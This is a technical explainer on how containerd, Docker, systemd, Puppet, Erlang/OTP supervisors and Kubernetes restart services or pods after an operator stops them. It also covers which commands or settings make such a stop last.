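containerd can also restart containers without Docker, and its method is closer to reconciliation. Each container can carry labels, short pieces of text that containerd stores with it. One label gives the desired status, such as running, and a part of containerd named the restart monitor checks and enforces it at a regular interval, for which the source code gives 10 seconds as an example.

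A second label holds the restart policy, and the options have the same names as Docker's. A third, `containerd.io/restart.explicitly-stopped`, records a deliberate stop. As in Docker, this record affects `unless-stopped` but not `always`. But the function that applies the policy has no equivalent of Docker's cancellation, so under `always` it allows a restart even if the label is set. A stopped container whose desired status is still "running" can therefore return at the monitor's next check, even if the daemon hasn't restarted. To make the stop last, the operator's program has to change the desired status or remove the restart labels.

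The same source file has functions that set the status and policy labels, but none that sets the stop label. A program that stops a container therefore has to write the label itself, using a value containerd can read, such as "true" or "1". If the label is missing or set to "yes", containerd treats it as false and, under `unless-stopped`, approves a restart.

### One container with two managers

One manager's record of an intended stop has no effect on another manager. The Docker documentation warns against combining Docker's restart policies with a manager such as systemd because the two conflict. For administrators who prefer systemd, it suggests having systemd start the container with `docker start`.

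Suppose an administrator runs a container from a systemd service and sets the container's own Docker policy to `no`. The service has `Restart=always` and runs `docker start --attach web`, which keeps running as long as the container does. An operator who doesn't know about the service types `docker stop web`. Docker cancels its restart manager, saves the manual-stop flag and ends the container, so the attached `docker start` command also exits. systemd has received no stop request, so `forbid_restart` is false, and about 100 milliseconds later it runs `docker start` again. Docker treats this as a start by an operator, clears the flag and runs the container. The container would have stayed down if the operator had used `systemctl stop`.

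## What can start a stopped service again?

`systemctl stop` keeps a service down only while systemd keeps track of the stop request and nothing else requests a start. Bugs in systemd have sometimes made it lose track of a stop request. Even when systemd works as designed, a stopped service can start again in many ways, because stopping it doesn't block later start requests.

### Stops that systemd lost

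The command `systemctl daemon-reload` makes systemd reread its configuration files while its services keep running. During the reload, systemd writes each service's state to a file, rebuilds its records in memory and then reads the file back. In 2013 that file did not include `forbid_restart`, the field that marks a stop as intentional. If an operator typed `systemctl stop foo` and someone ran `daemon-reload` while `foo` was still shutting down, the mark was lost, and systemd restarted `foo` once it ended. The operator got no warning, because systemd showed the service as "deactivating" both before and after the reload. Sylvia Else (2013) fixed the defect with 11 lines of code that write the field to the file and read it back.

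The defect was most likely to affect services that take a long time to stop. It could also affect someone trying to make a stop permanent. According to the manual page *systemctl(1)*, `systemctl disable`, which prevents a service from starting at boot, also reloads systemd's configuration. A service that disabled itself while shutting down could therefore erase the record of the stop and start again.

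The record of a stop therefore has to survive any change to the controller's memory. systemd copies the record at each reload, which works as long as its developers remember to include every field. Docker instead keeps its manual-stop flag on disk.

systemd also had a gap before it set the mark, while the stop job was still waiting in the queue. If the service happened to die during the wait, systemd applied `Restart=` as it would after any crash, and the restart undid the stop. In August 2017 Poettering added the check for a waiting stop job. His description of the patch gives the principle: "We shouldn't undo the job already enqueued, under any circumstances." A controller has to honour a stop from the moment it accepts the request, which may be well before it sends a signal.

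A stop request can also arrive after a crash, while systemd is waiting to restart the service. If a stop job was still in the queue when the restart delay ended, systemd used to reschedule the restart. A patch by Franck Bui in February 2022 made it drop the restart instead. This was probably a milder defect than the other two, because the restart stayed pending only until the stop job ran and cancelled it.

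A fix for the opposite fault made these checks more important. According to Launchpad's *systemd doesn't restart a service after crashes*, a report in Ubuntu's bug tracker, systemd sometimes left a crashed service down although its configuration called for a restart. The automatic restart failed because it conflicted with other queued jobs. The fix, which CentOS also distributes, lets an automatic restart replace those jobs. Without a separate check for a stop job, such a restart could also replace the operator's stop.

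A start request from outside can still cancel a waiting stop. Prashant (2022) described a program that asked systemd to stop an application and then, very soon afterwards, to start it. The debugging log suggested that the start request had cancelled the stop job, so the application kept running instead of restarting as Prashant had expected. The result is worse for an operator who wants the application to stay stopped, because any program that requests a start before the stop has begun can cancel it. Running `systemctl cancel` without a job number carries a similar risk, because it cancels all pending jobs, including any waiting stop.

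Strauss (2015) reported in *Auto-restart gets in the way of explicit stop requests* that systemd sometimes restarted a service after `systemctl stop` if the service ignored SIGTERM and systemd had to use SIGKILL. In the code described earlier, `forbid_restart` prevents this. The report doesn't give a version number, and nobody replied to it. A configuration reload during a slow shutdown, on a machine without Else's fix, would have looked the same to the operator, but the report has too little detail to confirm that this was the cause.

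### Sockets, timers and other triggers

systemd can start a service when something needs it, so that rarely used services don't have to run all the time. The most common arrangement uses a socket, an endpoint through which programs send data to each other. systemd opens the socket itself and listens on it. When a program connects, systemd starts the service and hands the socket over. A separate configuration file, called a unit file, describes the socket. A reply in Docker Forums' *How to stop the docker daemon, cannot find the documentation for docker.socket* prints the one for Docker, which tells systemd to listen at `/var/run/docker.sock`.

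Stopping the service leaves the socket open. Red Hat's support article *Warning* gives an example with rpcbind, a service that tells other computers which network port to use for certain programs. The operator stops rpcbind, and `systemctl` prints:

```
Warning: Stopping rpcbind.service, but it can still be activated by:
  rpcbind.socket
```

After rpcbind is stopped, the article's list of open sockets shows only a local socket held by systemd. Later, rpcbind is running again and listening on network port 111. An operator who stopped rpcbind to close that port would have to notice that it had reopened.

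An operator who stops Docker could restart it just by checking whether it has stopped. If the operator runs `systemctl stop docker` and then `docker ps`, which lists running containers, the second command connects to Docker's socket and causes systemd to start the daemon. The daemon then starts every container with the policy `always`, including any that the operator had stopped by hand earlier. The maintainers of one of Docker's own projects changed a step in their automated tests from `systemctl stop docker` to `systemctl stop docker docker.socket`, which stops both the daemon and the socket.

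Other triggers work similarly. A timer unit starts a service at set times, and a path unit starts one when a particular file or directory changes. Programs on the same machine can exchange messages through a system called D-Bus, and a message to a service that isn't running can start it. Plugging in a device can also start a service.

A service may have several triggers, and the operator has to find them all. In a 2013 discussion on the systemd-devel mailing list, someone stopped the printing service `cups.service` together with `cups.socket`, and the warning still listed a third unit, `cups.path`. A proposed patch would have made `systemctl` look for triggers before stopping the service. Poettering objected that stopping a service can also stop some of its triggers through dependencies, so an early check could list triggers that would soon be gone. He preferred to check afterwards, when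 the final state is known.

The sockets also have to stop before the services, as Evgeni Golov noted in a comment on a Red Hat bug about the same warning in the company's Satellite software. If the service stops first, a connection that arrives before the socket closes can start it again.

The warning is useful, but the service can start again even when no warning appears. According to a source code comment visible in another patch on systemd-devel, the warning covers sockets, paths and timers. A D-Bus message, another service's dependency or a separate management program can start the service without appearing in the warning.

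### Dependencies, upgrades and the next boot

A service's unit file can name other units that the service needs, with settings such as `Wants=` and `Requires=`. When systemd starts the service, it starts those units too. If an operator stops a database and a colleague later starts a web application that requires it, systemd starts the database again, and the colleague may not know that anyone had stopped it.

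If another unit lists the stopped service in `Wants=` or `Requires=`, systemd starts the service when that unit starts. With `Upholds=`, systemd starts the service whenever it finds it inactive, as long as the other unit is running. Systemd reconciles state in this case, though it otherwise reacts to events. `systemctl stop` still sets `forbid_restart`, but that only blocks the service's own `Restart=` setting. To keep the service down, the operator has to stop the other unit or remove the `Upholds=` setting.

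Dependencies can also cause a service to start by mistake. Rozet (2017) reported that whenever the network program openvswitch restarted, systemd also started neutron-openvswitch-agent, although the administrator had disabled it. Red Hat released a corrected version of systemd about four months later.

Package upgrades can also start a stopped service, because installation scripts often restart the services they have just updated. A script that uses `systemctl restart` will start a service that isn't running, while one that uses `systemctl try-restart` will leave it stopped. According to a Launchpad comment about a packaging tool, restarting a socket unit now also restarts its service. The comment is about services that are already running, so this may not apply to one that an operator has stopped.

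Finally, a reboot can start the service again. An enabled service has a symbolic link (a small file that points to another file) in a directory that systemd reads at startup. `systemctl stop` doesn't remove this link, so the service starts the next time the machine reboots, for example for a security update.

### What kill, stop, disable and mask change

systemd has stronger commands than `stop`. Poettering described them in a blog post, *systemd for Administrators, Part V* (2011), as three levels of "off": stop, disable and mask. He called stopping a "temporary and superficial operation". `systemctl kill` is weaker still and doesn't belong to the three levels.

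| Command | Effect on a running service | What can still start the service | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| `systemctl kill` | sends it a signal | its own `Restart=` setting and everything below | no lasting effect |
| `systemctl stop` | ends it | any new request, trigger or dependency, and the next boot if enabled | until something starts it |
| `systemctl disable` | none | an operator, another unit's dependency, or a trigger that is still active | until someone enables it |
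| `systemctl mask` | none | nothing that goes through systemd | until someone unmasks it |

`systemctl kill` only sends a signal to the service. systemd does not record this as a request to stop, so under `Restart=always` the service starts again, just as it does after an ordinary `kill`. Operators can easily mistake the command for a stop request because they name the service and go through systemd. Docker does treat the similarly named `docker kill` as a deliberate stop, so an operator who moves between the two systems can easily expect the wrong result.

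`disable` removes the symbolic links that start the service at boot or on certain other events. It doesn't stop a service that is already running or change `Restart=`, so systemd can still restart that service if it crashes. `systemctl disable --now` both disables and stops a service, but `systemctl stop --now` only stops it. Andy Pieters typed the second command expecting it to disable the service as well, and suggested that `systemctl` should print a warning or an error in such cases. Reindl (2019), in *Unexpected behaviour not noticed by systemctl command*, replied that there was no mention of disabling in the command.

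A disabled service can still start if its triggers are active. According to the current *systemctl(1)* manual, `systemctl` prints a warning when someone disables a service in that state. Poettering's post makes a stronger claim for `disable`, that the service no longer starts at boot, through its socket or through D-Bus. Disabling a service also disables its socket if the unit file lists the socket under `Also=`, but that doesn't close a socket that is already open. Other services can also still start the unit as a dependency, as Linux Audit points out in its list of common questions. Units that systemd labels "static" have no boot links of their own and start only when something else requests them, so there is usually nothing to disable.

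`mask` blocks all of these routes. It creates a link with the service's name that points to `/dev/null`, a special file that is always empty. The link takes precedence over the unit file that came with the package, so systemd has no instructions for starting the service and every attempt fails with an error. Fedora Magazine's *systemd: Masking units* explains that masking lets an administrator keep a service off when systemd would otherwise start it to satisfy a dependency. The mask survives reboots unless the administrator adds `--runtime`, which makes it last only until the next reboot. A permanent mask stays until someone runs `unmask`, so `systemctl mask --now`, which also stops the service, produces a latched stop.

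The `mask` command fails if `/etc/systemd/system`, where the link has to go, already contains a file with the same name. Administrators usually put the unit files they write themselves in that directory, so `mask` usually doesn't work for a program that a company wrote for its own use, though it works well for a web server from a Linux distribution. Adding `--runtime` doesn't help, because systemd gives files in `/etc` precedence over the temporary directory that the option uses. The administrator has to move the unit file away first. An operator who intends to rely on `mask` in an emergency should try it on the service beforehand.

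A mask can also disappear without anyone typing `unmask`. The command `systemctl revert` removes the mask along with other local changes to a service's configuration. A program with administrator rights can remove a mask too.

### Configuration tools as a second controller

Many organizations manage their machines with a configuration tool such as Puppet. An administrator describes how the machines should be set up, and the tool changes each machine to match. The description can include `ensure => running` for a service, in which case Puppet starts the service if it finds it stopped. Puppet is therefore a separate controller, with a desired state stored outside systemd. Some tools that deploy software from a Git repository use the same method.

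According to Puppet's *Running Puppet on nodes*, a program called the agent runs on each machine every 30 minutes by default. It sends details of the machine to a central server, which returns a catalog listing resources and the state each should be in. The agent checks every resource and changes any that are not in the listed state.

Suppose a company uses a service named `mailer` to send invoices, and a fault makes it send each invoice repeatedly. Its unit file contains `Restart=on-failure`, and the Puppet catalog contains `ensure => running`. The service has no socket or timer.

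- **14:02.** The Puppet agent finds `mailer` running and changes nothing.
- **14:10.** An operator notices the duplicate invoices and runs `systemctl stop mailer`. systemd sets `forbid_restart`, ends the process and leaves the service down. No warning appears, because no trigger unit exists.
- **14:12.** The operator runs `systemctl status mailer`, sees "inactive", and goes to look for the fault in the code.
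- **14:32.** The Puppet agent runs again and finds that `mailer` isn't running. It asks systemd to start the service. systemd clears `forbid_restart`, as it does at every start, and `mailer` resumes sending duplicate invoices.

The operator used the correct command, and both systemd and Puppet worked as designed. Puppet found that a service that should have been running wasn't, just as it would have after a crash. systemd normally shows a crashed service as "failed" and one that an operator has stopped as "inactive". That distinction could have helped, but a rule that only checks whether a service is running ignores it.

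The delay makes the restart easy to miss. If an operator is equally likely to stop the service at any point between two runs 30 minutes apart, the service stays down for 15 minutes on average. An operator who watches for five minutes after the stop has a one-in-six chance of seeing it come back. Otherwise, the stop appears to have worked, and the operator has no obvious reason to keep watching.

Stopping `mailer` again would keep it down for at most another half hour. Disabling it wouldn't help, because Puppet requests a start directly and doesn't need the boot links. Masking it would make an ordinary start request fail, which would protect the customers unless Puppet also lifts masks. The operator could instead stop the Puppet agent, but the machine would then miss every other configuration change. An operator who tried to switch the agent off by setting its run interval, `runinterval`,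 to 0 would get `mailer` back almost at once, because that value makes the agent run continuously, according to Puppet's documentation as quoted in an answer to Server Fault's *how to change the polling interval of the puppet master*.

The more reliable remedy is to change the catalog to `ensure => stopped` before the next run. The agent will then stop `mailer` again at its next run if a colleague, a socket or a reboot starts it in the meantime. *Service technique reports a warning after stopping a service* describes an example from Rudder, a similar tool. The administrator had specified that nscd, a service that caches names, should be stopped and disabled. The agent found it active and enabled, so it stopped and disabled it. (The bug in the title was only that Rudder also printed a needless warning.) If many machines share the catalog entry, the change stops the service on all of them,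 so an operator who wants to stop only one copy has to write an exception for that machine.

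## What happens when an Erlang process is killed on purpose?

The exit reason of an Erlang process can be any value in the language, so unlike a Unix exit code or signal number, it can contain an explanation. A program that stops a worker can therefore record in the exit reason that the stop was deliberate. The supervisor may still restart the worker, because under the default setting it does so whatever the reason.

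Many Erlang processes run inside one Unix process, so the Unix `kill` command can't end one of them without ending the rest. Instead, an operator opens a command shell on the running Erlang system and calls Erlang's own functions, identifying the worker by its process identifier (pid).

### Exit reasons and exit signals

According to Erlang/OTP's *Processes*, a process that has no more code to run ends with the reason `normal`. After a run-time error, the reason contains the error and the function calls that led to it.

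A process can try to end another process by sending it an exit signal with `exit(Pid, Reason)`. (This function is named `exit_signal` in the newest manual.) According to Erlang/OTP's *Erlang Reference Manual*, the receiver normally dies and sends the same reason to every process linked to it, including its supervisor.

A process can also trap exits, which turns exit signals into ordinary messages containing the reason and the sender's pid. The process then keeps running unless its own code makes it exit, so a worker that traps exits may survive `exit(Pid, shutdown)`. Supervisors trap exits too, since otherwise a crashing worker would also terminate its supervisor.

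A process that doesn't trap exits ignores an exit signal with the reason `normal`, so an operator can't stop it gently with `exit(Pid, normal)`. `exit(Pid, kill)` ends even a process that traps exits, and according to the *Erlang Reference Manual* the exit reason is then `killed`.

Virding (2017) showed in *Exit signals are funny things* that `kill` terminates a process that traps exits only when another process sends it directly. He started a process that trapped exits and slept indefinitely. A second process linked itself to the sleeper and ended with the reason `kill`, but the sleeper only received a message and stayed alive. When another process called `exit(Pid, kill)`, the sleeper died, and the shell, which was linked to it, received the reason `killed`.

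### Three restart types

Each worker has a child specification, an entry that tells the supervisor how to start, stop and restart it. Erlang/OTP defines three restart types that the entry can name:

- `permanent`, the default: the supervisor always restarts the worker.
- `transient`: the supervisor restarts the worker unless the reason is `normal`, `shutdown` or `{shutdown,Term}`, where `Term` can be any value.
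- `temporary`: the supervisor never restarts the worker.

The table shows what happens to a worker that does not trap exits:

| How the worker ends | Reason the supervisor receives | `permanent` | `transient` | `temporary` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its function finishes | `normal` | restarts | stays down | stays down |
| `exit(Pid, shutdown)` | `shutdown` | restarts | stays down | stays down |
| `exit(Pid, kill)` | `killed` | restarts | restarts | stays down |
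| Uncaught error | the error and the function calls | restarts | restarts | stays down |

A `transient` worker behaves much like a systemd service with `on-failure`. It stays down if it exits when asked to, but its supervisor restarts it after a forced kill. If a worker traps exits and ignores `shutdown`, and an operator then sends `kill`, the supervisor will start a new worker. Making the worker `temporary` would prevent this, but then the supervisor would not restart it after a crash either.

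The exit reason `{shutdown,Term}` can include an explanation. If an operator typed `exit(Pid, {shutdown, duplicate_invoices})`, a `transient` worker would stay down. But the supervisor does not use the explanation when deciding whether to restart a worker, and it would restart a `permanent` worker anyway.

### Can a supervisor rely on the reason?

The supervisor's restart rule does not depend on who sent the signal, because the exit message it receives contains only the dead worker's pid and the reason. If a faulty program sends `shutdown` to the wrong `transient` worker, the supervisor leaves that worker down as if an operator had stopped it.

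An exit reason can also spread through links to a process that nobody meant to stop. Suppose a `transient` worker starts a linked helper process, which finishes its task and exits with `shutdown`. The documentation for Elixir, a language that runs on Erlang/OTP, generally recommends this reason for expected exits. Unless the worker traps exits, it dies with the same reason and its supervisor does not restart it. If the helper had exited with `normal`, the worker would have kept running.

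A faulty worker can also exit normally. If an order-processing worker treats a broken connection as the end of its input, its function finishes and it exits with reason `normal`. A `transient` worker then stays down, and the failure is easy to miss because Erlang's standard worker types do not log an error for `normal` or `shutdown` exits by default.

A worker that exits with `normal` by mistake can also shut down other workers. Since OTP 24, a programmer can mark a worker as significant and set its supervisor to `any_significant`. When a significant `transient` worker ends normally, the supervisor stops all its other workers and then itself. This is useful when the group has finished a job together.

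Programs outside Erlang add another source of error. Erlang communicates with them through ports, which can have links, as processes do. In the forum thread *Linking a port / exit normal in case of kill -X &lt;os_pid&gt;*, a user started the Unix program `sleep` through a port and killed it with signal 9. The port reported exit status 137 (128 + 9), but the exit reason that arrived through the link was `normal`. The user had expected a different reason, but a reply said this was the intended behavior. A worker that needs to detect such a kill has to check the exit status.

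A supervisor that exceeds its restart limit exits with `shutdown`, the same reason a deliberate stop usually produces. If its own supervisor lists it as `transient`, as in an example in the Erlang/OTP design guide, the supervisor and all its processes stay down after repeated unintended crashes.

### Asking the supervisor to stop a worker

An operator can avoid relying on the exit reason by calling `supervisor:terminate_child(Sup, Id)`, where `Sup` is the supervisor and `Id` is the worker's name in its child specification. Partisan, a library whose supervisors can also watch processes on other machines, contains an adaptation of the supervisor code from OTP 24. For an ordinary worker, the code carries out the call in these steps:

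1. The supervisor looks up the `Id`, and returns an error if it has no such worker.
2. It starts monitoring the worker, so that it will receive a message about the worker's death even if the worker has removed its link.
3. It sends the worker `shutdown`, followed by `kill` if the worker has not ended within a time limit. The default limit is five seconds. If the specification contains `brutal_kill`, the supervisor sends `kill` immediately.
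4. Once the worker has ended, the supervisor removes the worker's exit message from its own mailbox.
5. It changes the worker's stored pid to `undefined`, keeps the child specification and returns `ok`.

The fourth step prevents a restart. The supervisor applies its restart rule when it handles an exit message, and here it has already removed that message, so even a `permanent` worker stays down. systemd and Docker set a flag before they send the signal, but an Erlang supervisor doesn't need one because it handles one request or message at a time and finishes the stop before starting the next.

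The worker ends up stopped even if it crashes just as the operator makes the call. If the supervisor handles the crash first, it starts a new worker and then stops that one, because the call identifies the worker by its `Id`, not its pid. If it handles the call first, it finds the worker already dead and removes the exit message as usual.

Stopping a worker with `terminate_child` also cancels any pending restart. When an attempt to restart a worker fails, the supervisor sends itself a message to try again. If the `terminate_child` request arrives before that message, the supervisor sets the worker's pid to `undefined`. It then ignores the message because the worker is no longer waiting for a restart.

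This protection is weaker for a `simple_one_for_one` supervisor, which runs many copies of the same worker. The copies have no `Id`, so the operator has to give a pid. If the supervisor has just replaced a crashed copy, the old pid no longer belongs to a living process. In Partisan's code, `terminate_child` then returns `ok` while the replacement keeps running.

A programmer can also set a worker's time limit to `infinity`, which makes the supervisor wait until the worker finishes cleaning up. If the cleanup never finishes, the call to stop the worker never returns. An operator can then send `kill` directly to the worker from another shell. The supervisor would normally restart a worker killed this way, but here it is already waiting for the worker to die, so it should treat the stop as complete.

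### What brings a stopped worker back

After stopping a worker with `terminate_child`, an operator can start it again with `restart_child` or remove its child specification with `delete_child`, which works only on a worker that isn't running. The supervisor deletes a `temporary` worker's specification as soon as the worker ends, so `restart_child` can't bring it back.

The documentation also says that the supervisor can later restart a stopped worker, and Partisan's code shows how this can happen without an operator requesting it. The supervisor records the stop only by setting the worker's pid to `undefined`, which it also does when a `transient` worker finishes normally, so it has no separate record that somebody wanted the worker to stay down.

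A supervisor doesn't record that a worker was stopped on purpose, which matters when it restarts several workers together. Under the default strategy, `one_for_one`, it restarts only the worker that crashed. Under `one_for_all`, it stops all the others and then starts every worker on its list. Suppose such a supervisor runs a database connection, a cache and a mailer, and an operator stops the mailer with `terminate_child`. If the cache later crashes, the supervisor starts all three, and the mailer resumes sending. Under `rest_for_one`, a crash restarts a stopped worker only if that worker comes after the crashed one in the start order.

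Deleting the specification prevents this, but the supervisor records the deletion only in memory. When a supervisor starts, it calls the programmer's `init` function, which usually returns a fixed list of workers. A restarted supervisor calls `init` again and starts every worker on the list, including those an operator had stopped or deleted.

| What happens after the stop | `terminate_child` only | `terminate_child`, then `delete_child` |
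|---|---|---|
| Another worker crashes, `one_for_one` | stays down | stays down |
| Another worker crashes, `one_for_all` | starts | stays down |
| An operator calls `restart_child` | starts | stays down, with an error |
| The supervisor restarts | starts | starts |

The table covers `permanent` and `transient` workers on the original list. A restarted supervisor has no entry for a worker that an operator added later with `start_child`, so it doesn't start that worker, even if it was running before. Restarting a supervisor can therefore undo an operator's additions as well as their stops.

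An upgrade can also partly undo a deletion. Erlang can replace a program's code while the program runs, and during such an upgrade the supervisor calls `init` again to update its list. In Partisan's code, this restores a deleted worker's specification without starting the worker, but a later crash under `one_for_all` would start it. To keep the worker off the list permanently, a programmer has to change what `init` returns.

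Erlang/OTP (2026) added `supervisor:stop` in version 29 to end a whole group. The supervisor stops all its workers and then exits, by default with the reason `normal`. But if a parent supervisor lists it as `permanent`, the parent restarts it, and the new supervisor starts all the workers on its original list. The operator can instead call `terminate_child` on the parent with the `Id` of the group's supervisor. Under `one_for_one`, the group then stays down until someone calls `restart_child` or the parent restarts.

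## Why does Kubernetes replace a deleted pod, and who decides how many should run?

An Erlang supervisor restarts a worker when it receives a message that the worker has died. Kubernetes instead counts the running pods and starts new ones if there are fewer than the number stored in its desired state. To stop a program, the operator has to lower that number and then find out who else can raise it.

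### Pods, ReplicaSets and Deployments

A pod is the smallest unit that Kubernetes runs. It holds one or more containers that share a network address and run together on one machine, called a node. People usually describe what they want in a manifest file and submit it with `kubectl`, the Kubernetes command-line tool, rather than creating pods by hand.

A ReplicaSet is a stored object that describes a group of identical pods. It contains the number of pods that should run, a template for making new ones, and a selector, which is a condition on pod labels that determines which pods belong to the group. According to the official Kubernetes documentation page *ReplicaSet*, a ReplicaSet replaces pods that are "deleted or terminated for any reason".

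A Deployment is one level above the ReplicaSets it owns, and it replaces one ReplicaSet with another when someone changes the pod template, for example to install a new version of the program. In an example from Kubernetes' *Deployments*, a Deployment named `nginx-deployment` with three replicas creates a ReplicaSet named `nginx-deployment-75675f5897`, which creates three pods whose names add five more characters to the ReplicaSet's name. An operator can therefore usually tell from a pod's name that a controller will replace the pod if it is deleted.

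### How the ReplicaSet controller counts

The ReplicaSet controller is the program that compares each ReplicaSet with the pods that exist. A copy of its source code on 51CTO, a Chinese website for programmers, shows what it does:

1. When a pod or a ReplicaSet changes, the controller puts the name of the affected ReplicaSet in a queue.
2. It takes a name from the queue, looks up that ReplicaSet and lists the pods.
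3. It discards the inactive pods.
4. It keeps the pods that belong to the ReplicaSet. These include any pod without an owner whose labels match the selector.
5. It subtracts the desired number from the number of pods left.

Google's *controller utils*, a copy of another Kubernetes source file, defines an active pod by three conditions. The pod has not succeeded, it has not failed, and it has no deletion time. With *a* for the number of active pods and *r* for the desired number, the controller computes

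d = a − r.

If *d* is negative, the controller creates |*d*| pods, and if *d* is positive, it deletes *d* pods. It creates or deletes at most 500 pods in one pass.

This formula doesn't use the reason for a pod's absence, which the code discards before the calculation begins. The queue holds only the ReplicaSet's name, so the function that does the subtraction receives no record that a deletion triggered it. The controller logs each deletion with a field named `delete_by`, but that field holds the name of a function inside the controller, not the name of the person who deleted the pod.

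The controller responds in the same way to many different events. When an operator runs `kubectl delete pod`, the command sets the pod's deletion time. When a node loses contact with the cluster, Kubernetes waits five minutes by default, then sets the deletion time of most pods on that node. When a node runs short of memory, its agent may evict a pod and mark it as failed. In each case the number of active pods falls by one, and the controller creates a replacement.

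The controller is designed to ignore who deleted a pod. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the ReplicationController, an older form of the same controller, does not distinguish pods it deleted from pods that another person or process deleted, so administrators can replace the controller without disturbing the running pods. A new controller only has to count those pods. A ReplicaSet controller keeps no record of deliberate stops, so it cannot lose one as systemd once did during a configuration reload.

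The controller does keep one short-term record, which tracks how many of its own pod creations and deletions it hasn't yet been notified of. It doesn't adjust the number of pods again until those notifications arrive or the record expires. Without this record, delayed notifications could make it create the same missing pod twice.

### Deleting one pod of three

The `mailer` service, which sent duplicate invoices in an earlier example, could also run on Kubernetes as a Deployment with three replicas, pods A, B and C. The table shows what the loop does after an operator deletes pod A.

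| Moment | Pods | a − r | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deletion | A, B and C running | 3 − 3 = 0 | nothing |
| Kubernetes sets A's deletion time | A shutting down, B and C running | 2 − 3 = −1 | creates D |
| D starts | A shutting down, B and C running, D starting | 3 − 3 = 0 | nothing |
| A is gone | B, C and D running | 3 − 3 = 0 | nothing |

The controller creates D as soon as A has a deletion time, although A's program is still running. According to a comment in the source code, the ReplicaSet is meant to create a replacement as soon as possible. By default a pod has 30 seconds to shut down after the first signal, so the operator's deletion can briefly make the problem worse, with four copies of `mailer` sending invoices for up to half a minute.

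Since version 1.35, Kubernetes by default counts pods that are shutting down in a separate field, `terminatingReplicas`. The operator can see there when old pods overlap with their replacements, but can't prevent it. For programs that must never run in more copies than intended, Kubernetes recommends a StatefulSet, a kind of workload whose pods have fixed names. Its controller still replaces a deleted pod, but waits until the old one has gone before creating a new one with the same name.

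Kubernetes replaces the pod even if the operator deletes it by force. `kubectl delete pod --force --grace-period=0` removes the pod from Kubernetes' records immediately, but this still leaves fewer pods than requested. An ordinary `kubectl delete` waits until the pod is gone before it returns, so the replacement is often already running when the operator gets the prompt back.

### Setting the number to zero

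The operator can lower the desired number with one command:

`kubectl scale deployment/mailer --replicas=0`

The Deployment passes the new number to its ReplicaSet, and the same loop runs. It now computes 3 − 0 = 3 and deletes three pods. Each deletion triggers the loop again, and once all three pods have deletion times, it computes 0 − 0 = 0 and creates nothing. The pods get a termination signal and a grace period, as they would after `kubectl delete pod`, and the only difference is that the stored number is now 0.

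If the desired number is zero, a ReplicaSet also terminates any manually created pod whose labels match, because even one pod exceeds that number. In an example in the ReplicaSet documentation, a ReplicaSet already has its three desired pods when someone creates two more by hand whose labels happen to match. The ReplicaSet takes over the new pods and terminates them immediately. The controller ignores pods with other labels, even if they run the same program.

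Running no pods requires setting `replicas` to 0 explicitly. OKD's *replicaset apps v1*, the reference for a Kubernetes distribution, notes that the field distinguishes zero from no value, which defaults to 1. Someone who creates a Deployment from a manifest without a `replicas` line therefore gets one pod.

`kubectl rollout pause` prevents changes to a Deployment's template from taking effect, but the existing pods keep running and the ReplicaSet still replaces any that are deleted. `kubectl rollout undo` returns to an earlier version by restoring only the template, so a Deployment scaled to zero stays at zero. An operator can therefore scale a faulty program to zero, go back to the previous version, and check the configuration before starting any pods.

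Stopping one particular pod of three takes more care, because the controller chooses which pod to delete when the operator lowers the number to two. It first deletes pods that have not been assigned to a node, then pods that have not started, then pods that are not ready to serve. Among the rest, it deletes the pod with the lowest deletion cost, a number that users can set with `controller.kubernetes.io/pod-deletion-cost` and that is otherwise 0. An operator who wants to remove pod B can give it a cost of −100 and then scale to two. If pod C is unready at that moment, the controller deletes C instead, and Kubernetes documents the cost as a preference that it does not guarantee to follow.

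Deleting B first and then scaling to two also usually works. The controller replaces B with a new pod, and when the deployment is scaled down, it will probably delete the new pod because that pod is not ready yet.

An operator can also keep a misbehaving pod for examination by changing its labels so that they no longer match the ReplicaSet's selector. The pod keeps running outside the ReplicaSet, and the controller starts a replacement because its count has fallen by one. When the operator later deletes the original pod, nothing replaces it because it no longer belongs to a ReplicaSet.

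### Restarts inside a pod

The ReplicaSet controller replaces whole pods. A separate program, the kubelet, runs on every node and restarts containers inside pods. It is a supervisor like systemd, and its restart policy is set in `restartPolicy`.

| How the container ends | `Always` | `OnFailure` | `Never` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit code 0 | restarts | stays down | stays down |
| Any other exit code | restarts | restarts | stays down |

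A container killed by SIGKILL is normally reported with exit code 137, and one killed by SIGTERM with 143. Both codes are nonzero, so `OnFailure` restarts the container after either signal. Pods in a ReplicaSet or Deployment can't use `OnFailure` or `Never`, because Kubernetes accepts only `Always` in their templates. A program in a Deployment therefore can't normally stop itself permanently by exiting with code 0.

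If an operator logs in to a node and kills the main process of a `mailer` container, the kubelet starts a new container in the same pod. The pod keeps its name and network address, and `kubectl get pods` shows one more restart. After repeated failures, the kubelet delays further restarts, which Kubernetes displays as CrashLoopBackOff. The ReplicaSet controller does nothing, because the pod remained active and the count never changed.

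The kubelet treats a pod's deletion time as a record that the pod should stop, so it ends the pod's containers and doesn't restart them, even under the `Always` restart policy. The controller, however, counts a pod with a deletion time as missing and starts another.

Because the kubelet restarts containers and controllers replace pods, an operator can't fix the problem by changing `restartPolicy`. A pod created by hand with `Never` stays down when its program ends because no controller owns it. If a controller owns the pod, the policy only determines whether the kubelet restarts the container before the controller has to act on the pod.

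### Restart rules for particular exit codes

The table above lists every restart choice the kubelet offered for ordinary containers until 2025. Kubernetes (2025) introduced restart rules in version 1.34, which let an administrator name the exit codes that trigger a restart. In its example, a container has `restartPolicy: Never` and a rule that restarts it if it exits with 42, the code its programmer chose for errors worth retrying. However, the sample program exits with 0 after a minute, so Kubernetes would never restart it. Version 1.35 turned the rules on by default.

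Under this rule, the kubelet restarts a container only if its program exits with the agreed code. The container stays down after exit code 0, a `kill` or a `kill -9`, so the kubelet doesn't undo a deliberate stop even if the operator bypasses Kubernetes. Unlike `Always`, however, the rule also leaves the container down after a crash the programmer didn't foresee, including an out-of-memory kill, which again appears as exit code 137.

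Kubernetes (2026) describes another action, `RestartAllContainers`, which was experimental in version 1.35. When one container exits with a listed code, the kubelet restarts every container in the pod from scratch. According to Google's *In-place pod restarts* (2026), the action has been on by default since version 1.36. Previously, restarting all the containers cleanly required deleting the pod and creating a new one.

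Kubernetes' design proposal *KEP-5532* gives two reasons for restarting a whole pod when one container exits. First, if a helper container that connects the pod to a remote disk fails and restarts, the main program may keep using an outdated view of the disk, so it should restart too. Second, a program that takes work from a queue can process one item, then exit with a code that means "next item", and the whole pod restarts with new work. The kubelet can distinguish this exit from a crash or a stop only by the agreed code.

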